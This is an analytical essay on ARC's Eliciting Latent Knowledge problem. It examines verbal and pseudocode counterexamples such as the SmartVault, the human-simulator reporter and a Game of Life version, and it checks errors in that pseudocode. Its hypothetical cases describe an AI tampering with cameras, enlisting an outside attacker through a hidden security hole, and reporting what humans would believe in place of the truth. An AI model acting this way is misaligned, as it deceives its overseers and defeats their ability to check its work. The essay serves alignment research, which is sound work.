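# Verbal stories and formal constructions as counterexamples to proposals for eliciting latent knowledge

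## What is a counterexample to a knowledge-elicitation proposal?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report honestly what it knows, including facts its overseers cannot check. The knowledge is "latent" because the system uses it internally but it does not appear in the system's normal outputs. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that works on AI alignment theory.

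Researchers have tested many proposed solutions on paper. One person describes a way to train an honest system, and another offers a counterexample, which is a description of a hypothetical AI on which the same training would yield a dishonest system. Early in 2022, ARC offered prizes for new proposals. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes. *ELK prize results* (2022) groups the main families of proposals by the counterexamples that defeated them.

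### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues explain the problem with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which protects a diamond from thieves. The building has many sensors and actuators (devices that act on the room, such as locks). No human knows how to operate them all together, so the owner trains an AI to do it.

The main component of this AI is the predictor, a model that takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. Humans watch the predicted footage and judge how good the outcome looks. A second model learns to imitate their judgments, and a search procedure looks for actions whose predicted footage this model rates highly. The humans do not have to understand the actions, so the vault can use defences too intricate for any person to follow.

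The weakness is that the score depends on how the footage looks. One plan might keep the robber out, while another might let the robber leave with the diamond after the camera feed has switched to a recording of the undisturbed room. Both plans lead to the same predicted footage and get the same score, so the search does not favour the plan that protects the diamond.

More cameras would catch the cruder tricks. Christiano and colleagues consider them a sensible precaution but do not want to rely on them. A sufficiently sophisticated AI might get past any set of sensors, and by then the owner would be installing sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI. Sending a person to look has the same problem, since the AI could incapacitate the inspector and forge the report.

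Their alternative starts from what the predictor must compute to predict well. If a robber tampers with the camera and the predictor correctly forecasts that it will still show a diamond, the predictor's computation must somehow take the tampering into account. In this sense the predictor "knows" about the tampering. If the evaluators could ask it whether the diamond is still in the room and get an honest "no", they could reject the plan without learning how the theft works.

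### The baseline strategy

To obtain such answers, ARC adds a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in human language. In a neural network, it would be an extra output branch that shares the predictor's existing computation. A proposal for solving ELK is a training strategy (a choice of data, objective, penalties and learning algorithm) that should yield an honest reporter. ARC also requires the new training to use a similar amount of computation to the original training and to leave the system's ordinary predictions about as good as before.

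The baseline strategy, the obvious one to try first, is to train the reporter on situations that humans understand, because humans cannot supply correct answers for situations that fool them. The developers let a weak AI operate the vault, using plans simple enough for people to follow. It occasionally tampers with the camera, but only in ways obvious to the people watching. Humans answer questions about these episodes, and the reporter learns from their answers. The developers hope the reporter will remain honest when a stronger AI produces plans that nobody can follow.

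The hope seems reasonable because the predictor has already worked out what is going on, and translating that understanding into words may be the most natural way to answer the training questions correctly. To see how it could fail, we need an account of how the predictor and the humans reason.

### Two ways to answer the same question

Christiano and colleagues use Bayes nets for this purpose. A Bayes net is a graph whose nodes are variables, such as "the diamond is in the room" or "the voltage on this wire". Arrows run from each variable to the variables that depend on it. Each node has a probability for each of its values, given each combination of values of the nodes that point to it. Together, these determine the probability of any complete state of the world. Inference means fixing the variables one has observed and computing the probabilities of all the others.

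A net with three variables and invented numbers is enough to show the calculation. Let D mean that the diamond is in the room, T that someone has tampered with the camera, and V that the footage shows a diamond. A human gives D a probability of 0.99 and T a probability of 0.01, treats the two as independent, and believes that the footage will show a diamond whenever either is true. After watching footage with a diamond in it, the human computes:

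P(D | V) = 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01) ≈ 0.9999

The human therefore answers "yes". The arithmetic is correct, and the answer is nevertheless wrong if a robber has faked the footage.

In ARC's test case, the predictor also reasons with a Bayes net, but a different one. It might have no variable for the diamond's location, only a variable for each point in space that records what is there. ARC uses the term "ontology mismatch" for this lack of correspondence between an AI's concepts and human ones. When the predictor forecasts that the camera will show a diamond because a robber will tamper with the camera, the values it infers must contain some trace of the tampering.

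A reporter could use this material in two ways. The direct translator, the reporter ARC wants, converts the predictor's values into human terms. When asked "Is the diamond in the room?", it searches the points in space for the diamond and checks which human category covers that position: inside the SmartVault, inside a robber's pack, or out of the country. If the diamond is in the pack, it answers "no", whatever the camera shows.

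The human simulator is the reporter that ARC fears. It takes from the predictor only the footage, the actions and the predicted further footage. It enters these into a copy of the human's Bayes net and does the inference the human would do, which in the example above gives 0.9999 and the answer "yes". It therefore reports what the human would believe after seeing the same evidence, whereas the direct translator works out what the human should believe. Researchers still use both terms, for example to explain ELK in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026).

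The table below extends two cases from the Alignment Research Center's account of the prize results. The question in each row is whether the diamond is in the room.

| What happens | What the footage shows | Human label in training | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody attempts a theft | Diamond on its pedestal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes the diamond in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
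| A robber holds a photograph crookedly before the camera and takes the diamond | A diamond, with the edge of a photograph visible | No | No | No |
| A robber fakes the footage perfectly and takes the diamond | Diamond on its pedestal | None (outside the training data) | No | Yes |

The top and bottom rows have identical footage. If the human also can't understand the actions, a reporter that imitates the human has no basis for treating the two rows differently.

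More generally, for a situation x, let o(x) be the footage and actions, z(x) the predictor's full internal state, and h the human's way of answering from footage and actions. The human simulator computes h(o(x)), and the direct translator computes t(z(x)), where t is the translation into human terms. The baseline strategy trains only on situations where the human is right. In all of these, h(o(x)) = t(z(x)) provided that the predictor is also right, so both reporters have the same loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. If the human labels even one case wrongly, the human simulator does better, because it copies the mistake. Christiano and colleagues set labelling errors aside because they think developers have plausible ways to remove them and the problem looks hard enough without them.

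Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, adjusts a model's parameters in small steps that lower the loss. When two reporters have equal loss, which one training produces depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a learning process to prefer some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. Developers can try to shape this bias with a regulariser, a penalty in the training objective that favours one kind of reporter, such as a simpler or faster one. Christiano and colleagues grant that realistic regularisation would exclude arbitrary solutions, such as a reporter that answers correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana", but the human simulator is a much more natural function. They conclude only that it is not obvious which of the two reporters gradient descent would find, and they consider this uncertainty enough to reject the baseline.

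### The builder and the breaker

ARC describes its method as a game between a builder, who proposes training strategies, and a breaker, who looks for cases in which they fail. A round has five steps, shown here with the baseline as the example:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy. (Train the reporter on questions that humans can answer with confidence.)
2. The breaker proposes a test case, a hypothetical world in which the strategy might fail. (The predictor and the human reason with different Bayes nets.)
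3. The builder describes the reporter that training should produce in that world. (The direct translator.)
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. (The human simulator.)
5. The builder may dispute the scenario, by asking for more detail, pointing out an inconsistency, or arguing that training would find the good reporter after all.

If the builder's objection succeeds, the breaker has to look for another test case. If it fails, the builder needs a new strategy, although in practice the builder can often revise the desired reporter first.

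In a second round, the builder asks a trusted human to operate the vault, try to fool other humans, and label the results. Suppose people could think of a hundred software vulnerabilities in the camera, and the operator uses number 9. An observer who considers only numbers 12, 17 and 90 will miss the attack. A reporter that imitates this observer will then give the wrong answer, which gives the direct translator an advantage in training. The breaker replies with a better human simulator that still reasons within the human's Bayes net, but more thoroughly, and checks for all hundred vulnerabilities. This reporter fits the new labels as well as the direct translator does. It fails later, on attacks that depend on facts missing from the human's picture of the world, such as an effect in transistors that no human understands.

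A breaker's general method for constructing counterexamples is to suppose that the model simply chooses its outputs to minimise whatever loss the builder has specified. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, its announcement of the contest, ARC told entrants to expect such counterexamples. A good proposal would explain why training does not produce such a model, or why the strategy works even if it does.

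### What the breaker has to show

A wrong answer alone does not win the game, since any reporter will give wrong answers if its predictor is ignorant of the facts. Christiano and colleagues ask the breaker to argue for three things:

- **The model understands the question.** It is enough if the model can predict how humans would answer almost any hypothetical question that clarifies the terms.
- **The model's answer is unambiguously wrong.** The question usually concerns something concrete, and the situation has to be a central case of its kind. A thief who swaps the diamond for a fake and runs away with the original qualifies. A thief who replaces its carbon atoms one at a time over many years does not.
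- **The model knows that its answer is wrong.** The most convincing evidence is a model that correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while denying that the event took place.

The hidden theft, as ARC describes it, meets all of these conditions. The predictor can forecast how humans talk about diamonds and rooms, the diamond is clearly gone, and the predictor correctly forecasts normal-looking footage because it accounts for the fake.

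The requirement about knowledge is the hardest to define. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition and instead offer a list of informal signs. For example, some feature of the AI's computation should reliably correlate with the fact in question, and that correlation should help explain why the AI performs well. They ultimately rely on human judgment, and defend this by pointing out that existing proposals fail in cases that leave little room for dispute. In the comments under *ARC's first technical report*, the post that announced the work, a defender of the method wrote that ARC had no precise definition of "no ambiguity" either, and acknowledged that its counterexamples might be flawed in ways it had not recognised.

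This defence seems good enough for the location of the diamond, because nobody will argue about whether a stolen diamond is still in the room. It helps less with what the predictor knows, because that depends on the predictor's inner workings, which the breaker decides in a verbal counterexample.

### The worst-case standard

Under the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) worst-case standard, a strategy fails as soon as someone finds one case in which it goes wrong, however improbable, as long as the case is logically consistent and physically possible. ARC acknowledged to contestants that such cases might or might not come up in practice.

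The standard for a counterexample comes from *My research methodology*, in which Christiano (2021) looks for training methods that admit no plausible story of serious misalignment. The bar for "plausible" is low, since he wrote in a reply to a commenter that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it is not. Some stories are still ruled out. For example, he withdrew a story about an AI that predicts the world by simulating it in fine physical detail, because no computer can run such a simulation of a situation that includes the computer itself. He then found that the same difficulty returned in a more complicated story with a less detailed simulation.

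ARC uses the standard mainly because it worries that a method that depends on AI being unable to outsmart humans may work until systems reach roughly human ability, then fail soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to find a replacement. A method that works in every possible case would avoid this risk, and nobody would need to know in advance what future AI will look like.

The worst case may also be easier to study. Thinking of a single way for an algorithm to fail often takes less work than finding out how it behaves in practice. Simple cases such as the Bayes net also become useful, because a method meant to work in every case must work in them too. Christiano and colleagues see no reason why a method should succeed with a realistic, messy predictor and fail with a tidy one. Christiano put the chance that ELK has a worst-case solution at perhaps 50 per cent.

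The standard limits what a counterexample can establish. A breaker who defeats the baseline has shown that it isn't guaranteed to work, but it may still work on most of the systems that people actually build. Christiano and colleagues list this possibility among the hopes of people who are optimistic about alignment. The game does not measure how often the method fails, which a developer would want to know when deciding whether to use it.

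### Descriptions and programs

Worst-case reasoning is routine in theoretical computer science, where the worst case is usually a definite object, such as a graph on which an algorithm runs slowly. Anyone who doubts the claim can run the algorithm on that graph. Christiano concedes that a story about an AI in the world can never be specified this fully, because too much is happening in it.

The counterexamples in this section are also descriptions rather than experimental results. Nobody built the SmartVault's predictor and tested whether the baseline strategy produces a human simulator. ARC compares this informality to that of a mathematician's informal proof, and it worked out one example in more detail using the Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid.

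It therefore remains open whether training could produce the reporter that a breaker describes. The human simulator is a candidate because it has the same loss as the direct translator, but gradient descent might not reach it. It is also unclear how much the result depends on the breaker's assumptions, such as how large the predictor's Bayes net is or how easy inference is in the human's Bayes net.

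A formal counterexample has to define its terms. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give mathematical definitions of the environment, the agent, its beliefs, the training strategy and honesty. They then prove that a training strategy with no preference among fully capable agents may produce an agent that imitates its evaluator, even if the evaluator made no mistakes during training. To make the definitions work, they assume that the AI and the humans describe the world with the same variables, which leaves out the ontology mismatch that ARC built its own test case on.

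## What does a verbal counterexample claim, and why do its authors trust it?

A verbal counterexample is told as one story but contains several claims, and it fails if any of them is false. ARC's reply to a strategy called "penalise complexity" is short enough to examine claim by claim.

### The complexity penalty

The baseline leaves a tie between the human simulator and the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider penalising complex reporters. Training would then minimise

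question-answering loss + λ × complexity of the reporter

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. When two reporters have equal loss, the simpler one has the lower total.

The direct translator at first seems simpler than the human simulator. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how humans see the world, including every concept and all the relationships between them, to reproduce the human's inference. A direct translator only needs a rule for finding each human concept in the predictor's state. Developers could widen this gap in complexity by training a reporter for one narrow kind of question, such as which places contain diamonds. The translator would then need rules for only a few concepts, while the human simulator would still need the entire human model to answer well.

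The breaker replies that the human simulator's complexity stays the same however large the predictor becomes, while the direct translator's can grow. The human simulator consists of the human's Bayes net, a method of inference and a way to extract the footage from the predictor. The direct translator has to translate the predictor's concepts into human ones, and the two sets of concepts can become more different. In ARC's example, the predictor represents the world in terms of low-level physics, and the translator must use that representation to report how many people are in a room. As one adds layers between the two pictures of the world (rigid bodies, then molecules, then atoms, then fields), the translation plausibly gets more complicated. Eventually it is more complex than a simulated human, even for one narrow kind of question.

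Suppose, using invented figures, that the human simulator has a complexity of 500 units whatever the predictor is like, while the translator's complexity is 50 units if the predictor reasons about rigid bodies, 200 for molecules, 800 for atoms and 3,200 for fields. The penalty then favours the translator for rigid bodies and molecules, and the human simulator for atoms and fields. But if the translator's complexity levelled off at 400 units, the penalty would favour the translator every time. The argument therefore requires translation to become harder than describing a human's whole picture of the world, not just harder as the predictor grows.

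Christiano and colleagues see no obvious upper bound on how complex translation could become. They concede that the physics example isn't particularly realistic and can't be extended forever, because the physical world has only finite complexity. But they expect other mismatches to have the same effect, and they point out that existing neural networks already look complicated enough inside that translation could be quite complex.

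### Six claims in one story

Written out, the counterexample says that at least one predictor exists for which all the claims in this table are true together.

| Claim | What ARC offers in support | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Such a predictor is possible | The physics illustration and the complexity of existing networks | Assumed, with some support |
| A bad reporter exists for it | A recipe: extract the footage, then reason as the human would | Argued |
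| The bad reporter fits the training data | Humans supplied the labels, so copying their reasoning reproduces them | Argued, on the assumption of error-free labels |
| The penalty favours the bad reporter | One cost is fixed and the other can grow | Argued in outline |
| Training finds the bad reporter | Its lower total of loss and penalty | Assumed here, left open for the baseline |
| The bad reporter gives an answer that the predictor knows to be wrong | The hidden theft | Argued from the example, with "knows" left undefined |

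ARC's best-supported claims are that the bad reporter exists and that it fits the data, because ARC describes the reporter directly. One complication is that inference in the human's net can be extremely hard. For example, if the person operating the vault writes a text and encrypts it, an observer would need an impossibly long time to recover it. ARC therefore lets the human simulator do the best inference it can, rather than perfect inference. A hard case would distinguish the two reporters only if the direct translator could solve it, and Christiano and colleagues think that encryption might be too hard for both.

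The claim that such a predictor is possible assumes that it can reason with a Bayes net and that its concepts can be far from human ones. ARC defends the first assumption by saying that a Bayes net is a plausible way to reason about at least some of the world, and that nothing about it is contradictory or physically impossible. The second is harder to defend. Elsewhere in the report, ARC says that a deep mismatch in physics is a useful mental picture but not very likely. A footnote adds that if one did occur, a suitable regulariser would probably pick out the right translation fairly easily. This weakens ARC's clearest example of a long translation. ARC worries most about a messy mismatch, in which the AI's concepts are neither higher-level nor lower-level versions of human ones. It gives no worked example of this and appeals instead to large language models, in which researchers recognise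 some structures and fail to recognise many others. ARC considers it an open question whether these models think mostly in human concepts.

The story depends mainly on comparing the reporters' complexity penalties, and the result depends on what "complexity" means. ARC mentions early stopping, which ends training before the model has fitted the data closely, and weight decay, which keeps a network's parameters small. It thinks essentially all such methods will fail in the same way, so it doesn't choose between them. The story itself uses description length as the measure of complexity. When ARC writes the penalty as code, it uses the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters, which a footnote describes as probably not the most realistic choice. These measures can rank two reporters differently, because a function with a short description may need large parameters, while one with a long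 description may need only many small ones.

Even if everyone agreed to measure length, showing that the direct translator is long would usually be much harder than showing that the human simulator is short. The breaker only has to describe one short human simulator, but has to rule out every short way of specifying the direct translator. ARC describes a possible short way in an appendix. Suppose the predictor reasons about quarks. Instead of spelling out which configurations of quarks are diamonds, the reporter could store a few facts, such as that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly, and then search for a function of the predictor's state that matches them. The stored part could be short even though the function it finds is long. But the human simulator also matches everything humans believe about diamonds, so the search might find that instead. ARC doesn't know whether anyone can set up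 the search to exclude it.

ARC leaves out one point that would strengthen the breaker's case, because it thinks the counterexample works without it. A predictor that forecasts human behaviour already contains a model of humans. A human simulator could use that model instead of including its own, so the simulator would need even fewer resources.

ARC says little about whether training finds the bad reporter. It writes that training will end up with whichever reporter has the lower penalty, which assumes that the learning process reaches the minimum of the objective and that no third reporter scores better than both candidates. ARC had left the outcome open for the baseline. Whether gradient descent can reach the bad reporter at all is a separate question.

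The claim that the predictor knows about the hidden theft seems safe, but it is in tension with the claim about how many instructions the translation takes. If a short lookup in the predictor's state gives the diamond's position, the predictor plainly has the information. If the translation takes more instructions than a complete model of a human's world, it is less clear whether the translator is reading off a fact or working it out. A stranger predictor therefore makes it easier for the breaker to argue that the penalty fails, but harder to argue that the predictor is plausible and knows about the theft. ARC needs one predictor that supports all three claims, and it has not shown what degree of strangeness would allow that.

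### The comparison with informal proof

ARC leaves out many of these details on purpose. It usually starts from a general idea that could become many different training strategies, and the breaker tries to defeat all of them with one story. If that is hard, the builder fills in more details, which gives the breaker a more specific proposal to defeat. This is also quick, because ARC can examine many proposals on paper in less time than it would take to build and run one.

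Christiano and colleagues call this vagueness a shortcut and compare it to the way mathematicians write informal proofs that they expect they could formalise if necessary. ARC's guiding principle is that it should always be able to make a story more precise on request. If every attempt to make a vague counterexample precise failed, ARC would take this as a sign that it had trusted its intuitions too far. ARC is also confident because it tried several other simple models of how a predictor might reason, including logical deduction, and found that similar counterexamples applied to all of them.

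A verbal counterexample is like an informal proof in one respect. A critic can ask for the next level of detail, and the author has to supply it or give up the claim. But readers have two further reasons to trust informal proofs. Mathematicians share definitions, so people who disagree about a step at least agree on what it means. They also know how to turn an informal proof into a full one, even if nobody does so. They would break each step into smaller ones until every step follows from axioms or earlier theorems by accepted rules.

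In ELK, a Bayes net, inference in it, a training loss and a penalty on squared parameters have exact definitions, but knowledge does not, and ARC doesn't expect a formal definition of the problem until someone has solved it. The direct translator is only partly defined. ARC can say what it should do in simple cases, such as finding a diamond among points in space, but has no general account of what the translating functions should do or why they should exist. In *My research methodology*, Christiano calls the problem statement "incredibly imprecise". He asks what makes a failure story plausible and which assumptions about reality a training method may rely on, and has no exact answer to either question.

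It is also unclear how to prove a verbal counterexample in full. Someone could fix two Bayes nets, a list of questions and a measure of complexity, then try to prove that the simplest translator is more complex than the human simulator. A proof would settle that comparison for one pair of nets. No similar procedure would settle whether the predictor knows that the diamond is gone, because nobody has agreed on what such a proof would have to show.

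Christiano accepts part of this objection but disputes how much it matters. He points out that theorists in computer science also begin with vague hard cases. They might ask what happens if a graph consists of two dense clusters with only two connections between them, and then tell a story about how an algorithm fails on it. They rarely have to write out the whole graph. He also argues that one can often make the important parts of an alignment story exact. If the AI in the story reasons by logical deduction, one can specify its formal language and the order in which it searches for proofs, and then show why this leads to misalignment in a toy setting.

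He also explains that people learn to tell vague stories well by repeatedly making them precise and seeing what happens. This is a reasonable account of why experts can trust a sketch, but it implies that their trust should depend on how many sketches have held up when made precise. ARC's 2021 report gives pseudocode for its penalties, but it takes only one test case, the Game of Life, unusually far towards full precision. That is a much shorter track record than the one supporting a mathematician's sense that a gap in a proof is harmless.

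Early cryptography may be a closer precedent than informal proof. Christiano says researchers began with stories about how someone might learn something about a secret. These stories only gradually became definitions such as semantic security, which roughly means that an encrypted message gives an eavesdropper no practical help in learning what it says. This history supports working with stories before definitions exist, but it gives less reason to trust any particular story. Christiano also grants that most of theoretical computer science moves through this stage quickly.

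Wei Dai, a commenter on the post, asked why the analogy with cryptography did not make Christiano more pessimistic. Christiano replied that, for almost any practical system, he would expect it to be easy to describe attacks that the system's security proof does not rule out. On this view, good definitions shift the difficulty to checking that they match the world.

### Testing a story by adding detail

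Christiano has no standard method of proof, so he tests a story by making it more concrete. One of his examples in *My research methodology* is an AI that earns high ratings from humans by corrupting the cameras they watch. He suggests several details to add. One is how the AI fools people. It might change configuration files in a way that creates a security hole nobody understands, and send an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. Another is what the attacker corrupts, such as the benchmarks for a new computing cluster that the AI is supposed to design. A third is the training algorithm, including how it searches for plans and how much of the budget goes to human ratings.

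Details like these may reveal a contradiction, in which case Christiano backs up and tries another version. They may also show that the story implies something odd about the world. He may then adopt an explicit assumption that rules this out and discard every story that violates it. If neither happens, he eventually becomes convinced that the rest of the story could be filled in consistently with everything he knows. Sometimes he has an argument for this, for instance that a large enough model could certainly compute a particular quantity, and sometimes he has only heuristic reasons.

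One of his checks applies to the complexity penalty. After describing the kind of model that training produced, he tries to refute the story by finding another model that does even better on the training data or that training would learn more readily. A direct translator with a short description would be such a model, so the breaker's story passes this check only as long as nobody finds one.

The method can also miss a gap in a story, because a missing step is easier to overlook in prose than in a proof. For example, one reader of the post could not see how Christiano's story about an AI that simulates the world in fine physical detail led to serious misalignment. The reader argued that the humans should notice that they can't learn anything they care about from the model, and have the AI look for a better one.

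Another commenter asked what counts as plausible, and noted that a loose standard would nearly require safety in every logically and physically possible case. Christiano answered that plausibility is a matter of degree and that he saw no need to draw a firm line. He was content if the most plausible remaining failure became less plausible as the algorithms improved.

Rohin Shah made the same point in more detail while drafting a summary of the post for the *Alignment Newsletter*. He liked the method but did not see how to tell a valid failure story from an invalid one. It seemed to him that one could object to any algorithm by saying that its designers cannot fully control what a model learns or how it behaves in new circumstances.

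Christiano replied that this was not yet a story, because a story has to end with something bad happening. Shah then supplied one that would fit almost any proposal. Developers train a model, and it learns a rule of thumb that works in every circumstance they foresaw. Then a circumstance they did not foresee arises, and the rule fails. Shah did not think this was probable, and he could not give a specific instance that would escape developers who had AI help. But the story seemed to meet Christiano's stated standard. Shah wrote that something in Christiano's head ruled out this story but allowed the usual ones, and he did not know what it was.

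Christiano answered that he starts from more or less the same story, then asks what about this rule of thumb and this circumstance leads to disaster. He agreed that the process involves discretion. Removing it would require adding detail until every parameter of the model was specified, which is not feasible for a model with a billion parameters. He therefore allows himself to press for more detail on any aspect of a story, but only a limited number of times before he accepts the story as plausible enough.

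Shah said this was the part where he did not think he could replicate Christiano's intuitions, at least not yet. He added that they did not disagree, and that he was describing his own abilities rather than judging the method. Even so, his remark points to a difference between failure stories and mathematics. A reader who doubts an informal proof can ask for the missing steps and check them without sharing the author's instincts. The reader can ask for more detail in a failure story too, but the reader and the author still have to judge when there is enough.

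## What happens when such a story is written out in pseudocode?

Christiano and colleagues worked out two of their arguments in much more detail than usual. In one, they move the SmartVault problem into the Game of Life and write both reporters in pseudocode, which is code meant for people to read rather than for a computer to run. In the other, they describe a robbery and give every event a probability. Both arguments contain mistakes but are short enough to check line by line.

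### A world made of cells

The Game of Life, devised by John Conway, takes place on a two-dimensional grid of cells. Each cell is alive or dead, and its next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are alive:

- A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives.
- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes alive.
- Every other cell is dead at the next step.

Some patterns persist under these rules. A glider has five live cells and reappears after four steps, shifted one square diagonally. Any finite pattern that returns to its initial state in a different place is called a spaceship (LifeWiki, *Spaceship*).

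In ARC's version, the Game of Life is the true physics of the world, and the predictor has learned it. The predictor assigns a probability to each complete history of the grid. After an observation, it sets the probability of every incompatible history to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. To forecast, it samples a history according to these probabilities and outputs what the humans would see in it.

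The humans see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block. They use changes in these counts to infer a short list of objects, with two catch-all categories for whatever they can't identify.

| Object | Live cells | Behaviour | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Varies | Grows and shrinks at random | Two objects collide |
| Stable | Varies | Still | Active turns into it on 10% of steps |
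| A | 4 | Still | Active decays to it on 5% of steps |
| B | 3 | Moves back and forth | Active decays to it on 3% of steps |
| C | 6–8 | Flickers | Active decays to it on 1% of steps |
| D | 5 | Moves diagonally | Active emits it on 2% of steps |
| E | 13 | Moves along a row or column | Active emits it on 0.1% of steps |

D is the glider, although the humans do not know that it is a particular arrangement of five cells. In one of its sample questions, ARC asks where a D at (4, 10) will be four steps later, and the answer is (5, 11).

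The blocks are too large for this question. A glider takes about 4,000 steps to cross a block diagonally, and while it is in the interior of an otherwise empty block, the count stays at 5. The humans can work out the answer from their beliefs about Ds, but they could not watch the glider make the move.

An earlier version of the example, in the unsigned and unfinished blog post *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, has more sensible sizes. The post came out of a week's work with Christiano. In it, humans see a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 counts, each covering 10⁷ by 10⁷ cells, and get a new frame every 10⁸ steps. A glider moves two and a half squares of this picture between frames, so its path is visible. The block size in ARC's version may be the 1,000 by 1,000 picture size, copied to the wrong place.

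### The two reporters, step by step

Every question has the form "What is the probability that this location contains this object at this time?" The direct translator, which the pseudocode calls `intended_translator`, answers as follows:

1. It calls a function named `convert_pattern` to get the cell pattern for the object.
2. It goes through the predictor's histories one by one and looks at the grid at the time in question.
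3. If the pattern is at the location, it adds that history's probability to the answer.

The human simulator takes a longer route:

1. For each of the predictor's histories, it works out the counts that the humans would see.
2. It passes the counts to a function named `human_inference`, which starts with the object histories that humans consider possible, discards those that would give different counts, and rescales the rest.
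3. It checks each remaining object history for the object at the location and time in question.
4. If the object is there, it multiplies the human's probability for the object history by the predictor's probability for the cell history, and adds the product to the answer.

This is more precise than the SmartVault story, since both reporters are now procedures. But ARC's version gives no case in which they disagree, while the earlier blog post does. It describes a glider protected by thick walls of unchanging cells, and an attacker who turns part of a wall into "soup", or unstable life, that regulates its own cell count. The counts look the same as before, so the human simulator reports an intact wall, while a direct translator would report soup. In the post, such soup is only hypothetical, and nobody seems to have built it.

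### The scaling argument

The pseudocode supports a comparison of complexity, the same one that defeats the complexity penalty in the SmartVault. Christiano and colleagues assume that most operations are simple to describe, including extracting the counts and checking whether a location contains a pattern. The comparison is then between `convert_pattern` in the translator and `human_inference` in the simulator. The only complex part of `human_inference` is the human's prior, which contains the rules for how objects behave.

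They then make the objects larger. `convert_pattern` has to represent every cell of each pattern, so its complexity grows linearly with the number of cells. They say the complexity of the human's rules grows more slowly. For large enough objects, the translator could therefore be more complex than the simulator.

They give no numbers, so the following figures are invented to show the shape of the argument. Suppose that each of the five objects A to E has n cells, that storing a pattern takes one bit per cell, and that the human's rules take 10,000 + 50√n bits. The two reporters are equally complex when

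5n = 10,000 + 50√n

which has the solution n = 2,500.

| Cells per object | Translator (bits) | Human simulator (bits) | Simpler reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 10,500 | Translator |
| 2,500 | 12,500 | 12,500 | Equal |
| 10,000 | 50,000 | 15,000 | Human simulator |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 | 60,000 | Human simulator |

A similar argument applies to computing time. Checking for a pattern requires comparing every cell, so the time grows linearly with the size of the pattern. The human's inference slows down less, because ARC assumes that the blocks get coarser as the objects get larger.

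The argument about time is weaker than it looks. For each of the predictor's histories, the translator makes one comparison, while the simulator checks every object history in the human's prior. If that prior contained a billion object histories and each check took as long as comparing one cell, the simulator would be faster only for patterns of more than a billion cells. A translator could also compare only a random sample of cells, though it would occasionally make mistakes. If the translator must compare every cell and the breaker may enlarge the world freely, the simulator eventually becomes faster, but the world might have to be very large first.

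### Do large patterns need long descriptions?

The linear growth depends on storing patterns cell by cell. Life enthusiasts have known for years that very large patterns can have short descriptions. LifeWiki's *Centipede caterloopillar* describes a spaceship of 361,070 live cells that Michael Simkin generated in 2016. Its bounding box is 622 by 647,036 cells, which would take about 400 million bits to store at one bit per cell. But the spaceship was built by a script that, according to LifeWiki, people have also used to make ships of many other speeds. One of the ships in *Caterloopillar WIP (all speeds < c/4)*, the forum thread about the script, has a minimum of 125,427 live cells. A translator that stored the script and a speed could rebuild either ship, and the larger one would need hardly any extra description.

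Suppose one recipe in the invented example produces all five patterns at any size. If the recipe takes 8,000 bits, the translator is always simpler, because the human's rules take more than 10,000 bits at every size. If the recipe takes 100,000 bits, the simulator is simpler for objects between 2,500 and 3.24 million cells, and the translator is simpler again for larger ones.

The patterns that `convert_pattern` has to supply should also have fairly short descriptions, because people tend to have words for things they meet fairly often. If a pattern has probability p of appearing at a given place and time, anyone who has the predictor's prior can identify the pattern with a code of about log₂(1/p) bits. A spaceship that turns up in one place out of a trillion needs about 40 bits, however many cells it has. The reporter would need to access the prior or include a copy of it.

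In Life, a copy of the predictor might be short. Christiano and colleagues rely on this in their reply to a proposed penalty on reporters that work with many different predictors. A bad reporter can avoid that penalty by memorising the correct predictor and giving nonsense answers whenever it is attached to another one. Memorising adds little length if the predictor has a short description, and Life is their example of a simple predictor with a huge number of parts. But a short description of the predictor also allows short descriptions of whatever it often produces. They accept something close to this when they write that a reporter for a very simple predictor ought to be compressible. They also note that a realistic predictor needs a complicated distribution over starting conditions, which would make the copy longer.

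These objections apply to penalties on description length. Decoding a 40-bit code might take an enormous amount of computation, which a time penalty would discourage. Training a neural network with a penalty on its squared parameters might never find the code either. The Life argument could therefore still hold for the penalties that developers would actually use, but nobody has shown this.

The assumption about the human's rules is easier to accept, although ARC asserts it without a derivation. Each row of the table of objects contains little more than a size, a kind of motion and a rate. A larger object needs only a few more digits, so the description grows far more slowly than linearly. Larger patterns can contain elaborate machinery, even computers, which might take many more rules to predict. But the simulator only has to reproduce what humans believe, and humans who can't follow the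 machinery will classify it as Active.

### Checking the code

Three of the mistakes in the pseudocode would stop it from running or make it do the wrong thing, and its design has two other problems.

| Function | Problem | Repair | Effect on the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| `human_inference` | Starts from `predictor_prior()` | Start from `human_prior()` | None once repaired |
| `intended_translator` | Adds up a number, then returns `sum(answer.values())` as if it were a table | Return `answer` | None |
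| `human_simulator` | Loops over `cell_traj` but reads `cell_trajectory` | Use one name | None |
| `human_inference` | Fails if no object history matches the counts | Let the human's prior allow every possible sequence of counts | Adds a requirement |
| `convert_pattern` | Returns one pattern for each object | Return a rule that recognises the object | May remove the linear growth |

The most conspicuous error is that `human_inference` uses the wrong prior. Taken literally, the code gives the simulated human the predictor's beliefs about cells instead of separate ones. It also removes the only item that the complexity analysis counts against the simulator. The surrounding text makes the intention clear, and `human_prior` is defined just above but never used, so substituting it is uncontroversial.

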